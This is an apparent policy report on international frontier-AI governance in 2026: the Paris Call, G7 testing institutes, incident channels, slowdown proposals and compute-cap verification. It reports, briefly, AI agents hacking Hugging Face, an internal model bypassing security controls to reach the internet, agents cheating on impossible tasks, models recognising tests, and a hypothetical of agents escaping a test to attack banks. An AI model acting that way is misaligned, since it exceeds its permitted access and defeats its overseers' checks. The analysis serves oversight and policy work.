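The shutdown clause is the developers' firmest promise. It expressly applies during training and internal use, so it would have covered the prototype behind the July attack. But a shutdown switch helps only if somebody notices the problem and decides to use it, and the Call sets no condition under which a developer must use it.

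The promise of "strict compliance" covers only standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so it adds nothing yet in a country that has none for frontier models. It will matter more if governments write such standards. The same clause calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", which is also more than the developers promise in their own part of the text. There they agree to support outside evaluators where this is proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements, so a developer that now chooses its own testers and sets their terms could continue to do so.

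Signatories have good reason to hold back some results, because detailed results from a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could help someone make one. But the publisher decides what is sensitive, and may classify an embarrassing result that way. The standard format, together with a shared public repository, may be the more useful part of this clause, because the Hiroshima reports have so far given readers few test results and no comparable answers.

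In the Call's heading on incidents, governments, researchers and developers are "committed to" information sharing and early warning. In the paragraphs below it, they only recognise the value of a common way to classify serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A developer could therefore keep an incident like the July attack to itself without breaking any specific promise in the Call.

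In the Call, governments promise secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. These channels could also matter for company reporting, because employees are among the few people who can tell when a published account of a company's safety work is wrong. But the channels alone would not be enough, because protecting someone from dismissal usually takes a law, and the Call does not change any laws.

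### Who signed

The official lists of signatories differ. The Canadian Prime Minister's list of 9 November has six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of G7 signatories to four. The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also included the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero.

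The wording also changed slightly. The Dutch text, like the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas where the signatories want quick results, but the Canadian version does not use the word.

The United States, Germany, Italy and the European Union are missing from both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but that his government did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Stanciuc gives no official reason for any of these absences. The US government's general dislike of international AI rules would explain why it did not sign.

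The absence of Germany and Italy is harder to explain. France, Finland and the Netherlands are under the same EU AI law, and it did not stop them from joining. Two of the companies that signed, Black Forest Labs and Domyn, are German and Italian. The reason may just be timing, since Japan and Britain were missing from the first list but appeared on the next one a day later.

The absence of the United States matters most. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made their commitments directly, so the Call applies to them anyway. But governments are responsible for carrying out its clauses on national standards, liability and whistleblowers, and the US government, which has authority over the three companies' headquarters, has not committed to any of them.

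### Scoring the governments

The G7 does not officially check whether its members keep their promises, but an outside body, the G7 Research Group, does. Its analysts select some of the commitments from each summit, in some years including ones on AI, and examine what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%.

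An average compliance score gives every member the same weight, which suits a promise about foreign aid better than one about an industry based mostly in one country. Suppose that, counting the European Union as an eighth member, five members scored +1 on an AI commitment, two scored 0 and one scored −1. The average would be 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, or a respectable 75%. But if the commitment concerned testing frontier models and the −1 belonged to the United States, the members that complied might have had no such models to test.

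A high compliance score can also mean that the commitment was easy to meet. A government can comply fully with a commitment to "discuss" the risks of frontier AI by holding a meeting, while a commitment to give inspectors access to unreleased models would be much harder to meet and much more useful. The scores measure what governments did rather than its effect, so they are a poor measure of whether G7 cooperation has made AI safer. They may also miss confidential cooperation between security agencies, because the analysts work largely from public information. The scores are most useful for comparing how different members handled the same commitment.

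### Whether soft promises lead to binding ones

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Call is too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk, such as a rule that no company may release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, as measured by a named test. Each company keeps its own thresholds and can change them, so any of the nine companies could keep every promise in the text and still release a model that the other signatories considered too dangerous.

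Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that they help governments and companies prepare for later laws. Negotiators find out what wording governments will accept, and companies set up the teams and procedures that a law would later require. The nuclear guidelines that preceded the 1986 treaties offer some support for this view. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

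The EU has combined voluntary commitments with binding law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how following it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that decline to sign must still obey the Act. A recognised way to show compliance is a much better reason to sign than a logo on the OECD's website. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, found that EU legislation influenced even the voluntary Hiroshima reports.

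AI companies' voluntary commitments have an uneven record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It broke each commitment into specific tests, such as whether the company publishes its safety evaluations. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model parameters from theft. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score zero on security. Even so, for about half of what the companies promised, outsiders could not confirm that they had followed through.

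More recent evidence suggests that companies respond to legal deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading developers, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks as compliance dates in the United States and the EU approached. Some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so it is not a neutral judge. But the law probably played a part, because Meta and xAI published these documents as the deadlines approached, though neither has ever completed the G7's Hiroshima reporting questionnaire.

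Voluntary commitments can supply the content of a law, but they seem to achieve much less when no law is expected. They can also delay legislation if governments treat a signed declaration as a reason to wait. In October 2026 the G7 digital ministers listed the Hiroshima questionnaire among the existing tools to build on, but did not propose making any of it compulsory.

The clauses on disclosure and shutdown would be the easiest parts of the Paris Call to turn into law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already publicly accepted them, and would gain from a law that held Google, Meta and xAI to the same terms. However, a law covering training and internal use would have to be American.

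## Shared testing and incident warnings

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its staff run the models themselves, so they do not have to rely on a developer's claims about what a model can do. Other G7 governments benefit only if the institute can test the models that matter and shares its findings.

### What a government test involves

The institute first needs the developer to give it access to the model. At a minimum, testers can send the model requests and read its replies, as a customer would. Fuller access can include the model's internal workings, or a version without its usual safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that replies alone are not enough for many rigorous audits.

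The testers then decide what to measure and choose tasks that measure it. To test whether a model can break into computers, for instance, they might hide a password on a practice machine and see whether the model retrieves it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the institutes' international network, notes that a model may score higher on questions it saw in training, and that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

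Next, the testers look for the instructions, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. If they give up too early, they will report that the model lacks an ability it has. Finally, they score the answers. A computer can check a password, but longer answers need a judge, which is often another AI model. The guide tells testers to compare a sample of the AI judge's verdicts with human ones.

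A bad test result does not automatically stop a release. The American and British institutes depend on developers' cooperation and have no general power to block a model. The European Commission has more authority because the AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models and restrict them in the EU market. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not disclose its text, metrics or start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

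The French institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited resources to decide beforehand which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, according to UK AISI's 2026 post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. This is good advice for governments too. If nobody has decided how to respond to a serious finding, the model may still go on sale right after an institute's testing uncovers one.

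### Which G7 members can test

Most agreements between institutes and developers are unpublished, so the table lists only what each body is known to do. Some bodies may be able to do more.

| Member | Body | Known testing role |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Translates and analyses in joint tests; no record of running the models |
| France | INESIA | Ran variations of a joint test of AI agents in 2025 |
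| Germany | German AI Security Institute | Started in August 2026 |
| Italy | None in the international network | Takes part only through the EU |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ran its own Japanese-language test in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests leading models before release; co-led joint tests |
| United States | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Has tested leading models before release; absent from the latest joint test |
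| European Union | AI Office | Ran joint cyber tests in 2025; can demand access by law |

The British and American institutes have come closest to the joint testing that a G7 scheme would need. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

The American body, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since become a less dependable partner. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This raises doubts about its independence, because allies can no longer be sure that only engineers influenced a reassuring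 result.

Germany decided only on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, and its scope was still unsettled in August, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, though four cities were still competing to host it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks the choice of city matters far less than the institute's mandate and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

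### One model, three scores

The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name about a year later, when it narrowed its work to the science of testing. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

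The network has published three joint exercises, all meant to compare methods and not to clear a model for release. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores, in percent:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
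| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The initial gap in mathematics scores was 6.5 points, although the British and American teams estimated the uncertainty in their own scores at about half a point. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

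The gap in reading comprehension scores came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American score is closer to what the model can do, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get from it.

For a dangerous skill, governments should care more about the higher figure, because a determined attacker will also refine their instructions. Suppose this had been a test of hacking and the G7 had agreed to hold back any model that scored above 80. The G7 would have held back the model based on the American test, but not based on the British or Singaporean tests. So a shared threshold is of little use unless the governments also agree on how hard testers must try.

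### Ten languages, then agents

The second exercise, led by Singapore in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold up outside English. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered requests in ten languages. The requests covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, and included attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly better in English than in most other languages. They did worst on the attempts to trick them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably.

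An AI judge also scored the answers, and in Japanese it disagreed with the human reviewers 18.9% of the time. It often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

Some test questions did not work in every country, because even friendly countries with similar laws can disagree on the right answer. One question tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, 50 years after the poet's death, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there.

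The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. In the Singapore-led part, two models worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and testers watched for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The comparison is rough because the topics and models differed, but it suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out as an agent. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the AI judges were more lenient.

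In the British-led part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The practice machines had faults in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. The network therefore recommends checking that an agent can complete every task. A year later, impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to cheat, so the same check would also have been a safety measure.

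Testers learned a good deal about method from these exercises, but the ability to test spread unevenly. Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models themselves. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model in any of them. Canada is rich, so a lack of money alone does not explain this, and the documents do not show whether it chose the role. Adan and colleagues suggest giving every participant direct access to the model and letting each lead at least one part of the work. The last joint exercise they found was published in July 2025, and the United States did not take part in it.

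### Whether joint testing gives false assurance

If seven governments announce that a model has passed, their results count as seven confirmations only if the tests could fail in different ways, though the public may not make that distinction. Suppose, hypothetically, that two institutes' tests each miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss the ability only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if they use the same tasks, software and AI judge, they will mostly fail in the same cases, and both will miss it close to 30% of the time.

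Common methods make results easier to compare but make agreement between institutes less informative. A sensible compromise would be for every institute to run a shared core of tests in the same way, and also to design and run its own private tests. This would cost more, and Canada, Germany and Italy would need more capacity to do their share.

Passing a test is also weak evidence about anything the test did not cover. The network's July 2026 guide covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, how a model tends to behave, and whether it really helps a person do harm, though it refers readers elsewhere for some of these. The network plans to address agents next. One recommendation from the third exercise was to make tasks realistic, because models can sometimes recognise a test.

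Testing is still useful despite these limits, since the alternative is often to rely on the company's own account. Much of the danger is that people may take "passed" to mean that a model is safe. The network's members agree that testers should describe how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities and how uncertain the result is. A statement such as "Two teams spent three weeks and could not get the model to do this" is useful, and ministers should not shorten it to "safe".

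### The technology stability board

On 22 September 2026, Canada's minister Evan Solomon spoke to his G7 counterparts about an international AI safety organisation, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. He had also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the Friday before. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a global body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, as Karadeglija reports.

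Carney, a former central banker, once chaired the Financial Stability Board. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors founded its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that national authorities could share information about risks to the whole financial system. In April 2009, during the much larger global financial crisis, the G20 leaders expanded the forum to include all G20 countries and gave it its present name.

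The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and national regulators decide whether to apply its recommendations. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, calls it an advisory body. Its main tool is peer review, as in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that in October 2026 the board sent the G20 a review that identified gaps in how governments provide temporary public funding to support failing banks.

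Several of these features would suit AI. The G7 could set up a board without a treaty and admit other countries later, and its members could review one another's institutes.

But the Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks or approve their products. Its members already have national regulators with legal power over banks, and these regulators have spent decades agreeing on measures such as how much capital a bank needs. Solomon's board would be closer to a joint safety institute than to its namesake, because it would evaluate the models. That work requires laboratories, expert staff and access to unreleased American products.

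The two jobs also need different members. A board that watches for shared weaknesses benefits from including as many countries as possible, and the Financial Stability Board includes China and Russia. The United States would be very unlikely to let a board with those members inspect an unreleased model.

Carney's own worry seems closer to the concerns of financial regulators. In June, after Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable, he warned about relying too much on a few AI models and compared this with the systemic risks of 2008 (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Testing models before release would not help a hospital that suddenly loses access to the one it uses. A board that tracked how many banks and hospitals depend on the same model might at least identify this risk in advance.

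By early December 2026 the board was still only a proposal, as far as public reports show. The next G7 meeting on the subject leaned towards using existing bodies instead.

### The October statement and its four channels

All G7 members, the EU and the OECD took part in the digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October. The chair's statement calls for a coordinated approach to understanding frontier AI risks and incidents and sharing information about them. 春夏冬 reports that the approach would build on existing work, including the testing network, the standards organisations and the Hiroshima reports, with developers cooperating voluntarily. What counts as an incident and how quickly a government should report one remain open.

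A footnote to the statement lists the four existing channels through which a warning might travel. In a hypothetical case, AI agents at an American developer find an unknown flaw in banking software during an internal test and use it to break into a payment company that serves banks in Milan and Osaka. The model behind the agents is not due for release.

| Channel | Where it belongs | What it would probably hear about |
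|---|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Digital ministers | AI agents that escaped a test |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies | A flaw in banking software |
| Cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Trouble at a payment company |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | Foreign ministers | A possible attack from abroad |

The warning could stall before it reached any of these groups. Staff at the developer have to notice the break-in and then decide to tell the authorities, and the Paris Call sets no deadline for reporting it. The US government then has to decide whether to tell its allies. It might wait until it understands the cause, or until the software company has a fix ready. Its intelligence agencies might prefer to say nothing about a flaw they could use themselves.

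Suppose the United States shares what it knows, but each American agency tells only its usual partners. Italy's central bank learns that payments are failing and suspects criminals, while the foreign ministry suspects a hostile state. A third office has a note about misbehaving AI agents in California but no reason to connect it with a bank in Milan. All three have received warnings, but none has enough information to work out what is happening.

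The optional high-level group could solve this problem, because its members could combine their information within hours. It would need people on call at night and a contact list, which is difficult for the G7 because it has no permanent secretariat. The job of convening the group would presumably pass to a new presidency every January. In 2027 that would be the United States, so in this example the government with the most reason to keep quiet would also be responsible for calling the meeting. Letting any member convene the group would avoid this. The group still could not help with the first two delays, since it can only discuss what somebody has reported.

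Once a warning arrives, a bank or hospital has to find out whether it uses the affected product. In May, the cybersecurity working group published a list that could help, setting out the minimum information about an AI system's components that should accompany the system. Germany and Italy negotiated the list, according to a G7 (2026) document. If its supplier has provided this information, a bank could check in minutes whether it has the faulty component.

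The G7's finance ministers plan to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through a hypothetical crisis. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that no date had been given, and that the cyber expert group had already simulated a large cyber attack across the G7 on 18 May. Such exercises are cheap and tend to expose mundane but serious problems, such as an out-of-date telephone number. But if only financial officials take part, the exercise will not test whether a warning gets from one channel to another, the step that failed in the imaginary case.

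### What governments would keep from one another

The Paris Call already lets its signatories withhold sensitive test results. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible with "selective disclosure", as UK AISI describes it. Testers would explain a test's purpose and methods but hold back dangerous questions and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

If an institute passes a developer's trade secrets or other confidential information to six other governments, the developer may give it less next time, and most institutes cannot compel developers to cooperate. An agreement could address this by stating in advance what an institute may share without asking the developer, such as the fact that it has found a serious risk.

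Classified findings are harder to share across the G7. Canada, Britain and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with Australia and New Zealand, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not. Muncaster notes that in June 2026 the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a rare joint warning that frontier AI would transform hacking and defence within months. That warning was public, but a secret one could reach Australia, which is outside the G7, long before France or Japan.

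Governments could avoid much of this by separating the warning from the evidence. An alert that tells banks to install an update today need not reveal which model found the flaw, or how. But attackers can study the update to work out what it fixes, and AI makes that faster. All seven governments would need the alert at about the same time, because a country that received it a week later could be worse off than if nobody had published the update.

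## A joint slowdown and how it could be verified

Test results and warnings help only if somebody has time to act on them. By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies doubted there would be enough time, because AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei wrote that this process had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly that summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models.

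People who want to slow AI down may have any of four measures in mind:

| Measure | What stops | What carries on | Would it have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | Access for outsiders | Training and internal use | No, because OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | Use of the new model to develop stronger ones | Sales of the model, and its use in safety work | Probably not, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills |
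| Cap on training | Training runs above a set size | Smaller runs and existing models | Only if the prototype's training exceeded the cap |
| General pause | All training of stronger models | Existing models | Only if it began before OpenAI trained the prototype |

A slowdown is meant to give people time to build secure test environments, which it cannot replace, and to study current models before stronger ones arrive.

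### Who is asking for what

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 makes the smallest request and has the most signatures from inside the industry. By early August, 1,324 employees had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). The signatories want Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that governments would need if they chose to slow automated AI development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one now. A government could grant the request by funding research on verification.

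Amodei signed the letter and has since gone further. His plan of November 2026 sets out five principles for an American law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (summarised in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. If a new model was significantly more capable than the last, developers would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. A model that passed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

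Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. He says the company may lengthen it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will come between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total only 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the legal wait might be long enough, but the voluntary one is far too short. These totals hold only if companies do not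 make up the lost time between waits, though they would certainly try.

Häggström wants to stop AI development altogether. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't remove the danger. More than 50,000 people have signed a 2025 statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He also thinks earlier calls for a slowdown came too soon. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio were among those who asked for a six-month pause in 2023, according to Gizmodo, but the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave.

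A group of governments issued a text with a stronger title, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September 2026. The prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, head the list of signatories on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Leaders of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission signed with them. They call for three things:

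1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

None of this is a slowdown, though mandatory testing could delay a release, and a meeting called when a capability threshold is reached might agree on something stricter. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign this text at its launch. Canada also signed the Paris Call in November, but Germany did not. France, Japan and Britain signed only the Paris Call. Italy and the United States were not among the early signatories of either text.

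The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could well lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The halt could last for decades. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of where licensing might begin, so the treaty would ban training runs that could have been licensed under their plan.

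Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the treaty could open some routes to authoritarian control. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Whether the treaty is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Even decades of delay will seem reasonable to someone who accepts their premise of at least a 10% chance of extinction, but not to someone who puts the chance at one in a million.

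### The opposition to any slowdown

Parekh recounts that Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly backed Amodei's September plan, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented, and Washington then called the plan a hoax. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal. Huang's financial interest, like Amodei's, is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong.

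Opponents of any slowdown mostly cite delayed benefits, regulatory capture and competition from China. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a further argument against a full pause, calling it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. For example, chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause, so the first models trained afterwards could be a much bigger jump than any earlier step. Rivals that had ignored the pause would also have caught up.

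Leicht still supports being able to slow down, for a reason that should interest opponents of regulation. If AI moves so fast that it frightens politicians, he expects them to take blunt measures such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. A moderate speed limit might prevent this. David Sacks, who opposes Amodei's bill, is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement. Leicht reads him as suggesting that companies use more compute for products and less for self-improvement, which they may not be able to control. If companies did this voluntarily, AI development would slow somewhat without a new law.

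### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI paused some of its work more than once in 2026. In July, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model then got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

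OpenAI used the pause to change how it works. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes frontier training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A single company can evidently stop for a week or two, fix a specific problem and start again.

No rival is publicly known to have stopped training during OpenAI's pause. About two months later, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest. Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. Anthropic's measures look more like a separate decision than a response to OpenAI's pause. Google, Meta and xAI have announced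 nothing comparable, although Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift some compute from research to serving customers.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Parekh reports that he puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over China at no more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, and 90 days is half. Those figures overstate the harm the proposed wait would do to a developer, because it could still sell the new model in the meantime and would lose only the model's help with research. They still help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

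Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these steps. One morning's share price is only slight evidence against the idea that markets punish every delay.

### Checking a cap on training

If several countries agree to slow down, each will want to know that the others are doing so. A cap on training is the easiest of the four measures to check from outside, because a frontier model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors could work in five steps.

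Each government would require the owners of large data centres to report each site's location, chips and power use. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. A G7 agreement could begin with much larger sites and still cover frontier training.

Inspectors would count the chips by comparing the number each company declares with the manufacturers' sales records. If a company has bought 120,000 chips and declares 100,000, it would have to account for the other 20,000. Electricity use would provide a second check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a grid operator.

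*Estimate the compute.* The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the top speed of each, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation), times the length of the run. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so the site could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The same arithmetic gives the time it would need to reach various limits, compared with a room of 16 chips:

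| Limit (FLOP) | 100,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 4 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 500 years |

The table shows why the draft treaty can leave very small clusters alone. It also shows that a large site could break the treaty's ban in a single working day, so monthly inspections would be much too slow without a continuous record of what the chips were doing.

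The estimate is precise enough to tell 10²⁴ from 10²⁶, but not to settle a dispute over a narrow breach. The 90-day total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ if the real utilisation were 30%, and 3.9 × 10²⁶ if it were 50%. Many chips also run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to define what counts as an operation.

*Inspectors would check how the owner uses the chips.* A chip count shows only the most computing a site could do. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one to answer customers' questions (inference). Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later report the type of work, so fewer inspections would be needed.

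*Protect whistleblowers.* Someone who works at a site may know its records are false. The reporting channels that governments promised in the Paris Call would help here only if they also reached foreign inspectors and overrode confidentiality agreements. This step is inexpensive and the most likely to expose a deception that the other four miss.

Much of this could start now. Companies already know where their chips are, and governments know how to check sales records and electricity bills and inspect buildings. But companies have no legal duty to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues' coalition would still have to develop the devices that distinguish training from inference. Even rough estimates of past training runs are patchy. When the same researchers compared well-known models, they had confident figures for only some, because developers publish so little.

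### What a chip count would miss

Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed cap. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 8 × 10²⁴ when the cap began. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so within three years a developer could legally train something better. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but that would restrict more and more ordinary work. The draft treaty also restricts some research on training methods. That would be much harder to enforce, since a new idea needs no data centre, and governments would have to decide which computer science people may do.

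A developer could also split one training run among many sites. A thousand rooms with 16 chips each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days if they worked as efficiently as a single site. Slow connections between the rooms would waste much of their capacity, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the run would take only 18 days. The 16,000 chips would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, so inspectors would be more likely to notice the purchases than the rooms.

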